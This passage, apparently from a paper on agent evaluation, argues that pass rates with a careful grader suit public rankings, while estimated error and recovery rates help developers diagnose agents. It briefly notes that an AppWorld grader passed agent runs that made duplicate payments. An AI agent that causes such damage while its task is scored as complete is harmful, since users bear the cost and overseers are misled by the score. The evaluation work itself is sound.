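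Pass rates are also more objective than error and recovery rates, though not perfectly. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.958). Labelling errors and recoveries takes more judgement, and a different definition of recovery can change the ranking of agents, as it did for GPT-6.1-sol and Gemma-4-31B.

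A more basic argument for pass rates is that users want finished tasks. An agent that makes ten errors and fixes them all is more useful than one that makes a single fatal error. But users also care about damage and delay, and the grader passed the AppWorld runs with duplicate payments. A stricter grader could catch these payments without anyone estimating error or recovery rates, and is probably the better solution when the damage is easy to define. Error and recovery rates are more useful when the damage depends on how long an error lasts, such as when an agent leaves a faulty setting in a live system.

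The best argument for rates is that they help diagnose why an agent does better or worse. Splitting agent A's gain, for example, shows that better recovery contributed more than twice as much as fewer errors. ParaRecover offers some evidence that such detail also helps to improve agents. When Guan and colleagues used their scores to train Qwen3-8B, its pass rate on recent errors rose from 91.8% to 94.3%, and its efficiency score, calculated automatically from the number of rounds, rose from 36.5 to 40.9.

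Predicting performance on a new scaffold is currently a weaker reason to compare agents on rates. The first section's forecast for agents A and B assumed that a new scaffold would halve both agents' recovery rates. Woo and colleagues' results for Llama show that such an assumption can be badly wrong. Additive models of pass rates already predict results for untested pairs of model and scaffold fairly well, so a forecast from rates would have to do better to justify the labelling.

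Pass rates with a careful grader are the better default for a public ranking. A developer deciding what to fix should label a sample of runs and estimate λ and μ together, since either rate alone can mislead. For example, an agent can have a high recovery rate because it keeps making trivial errors.
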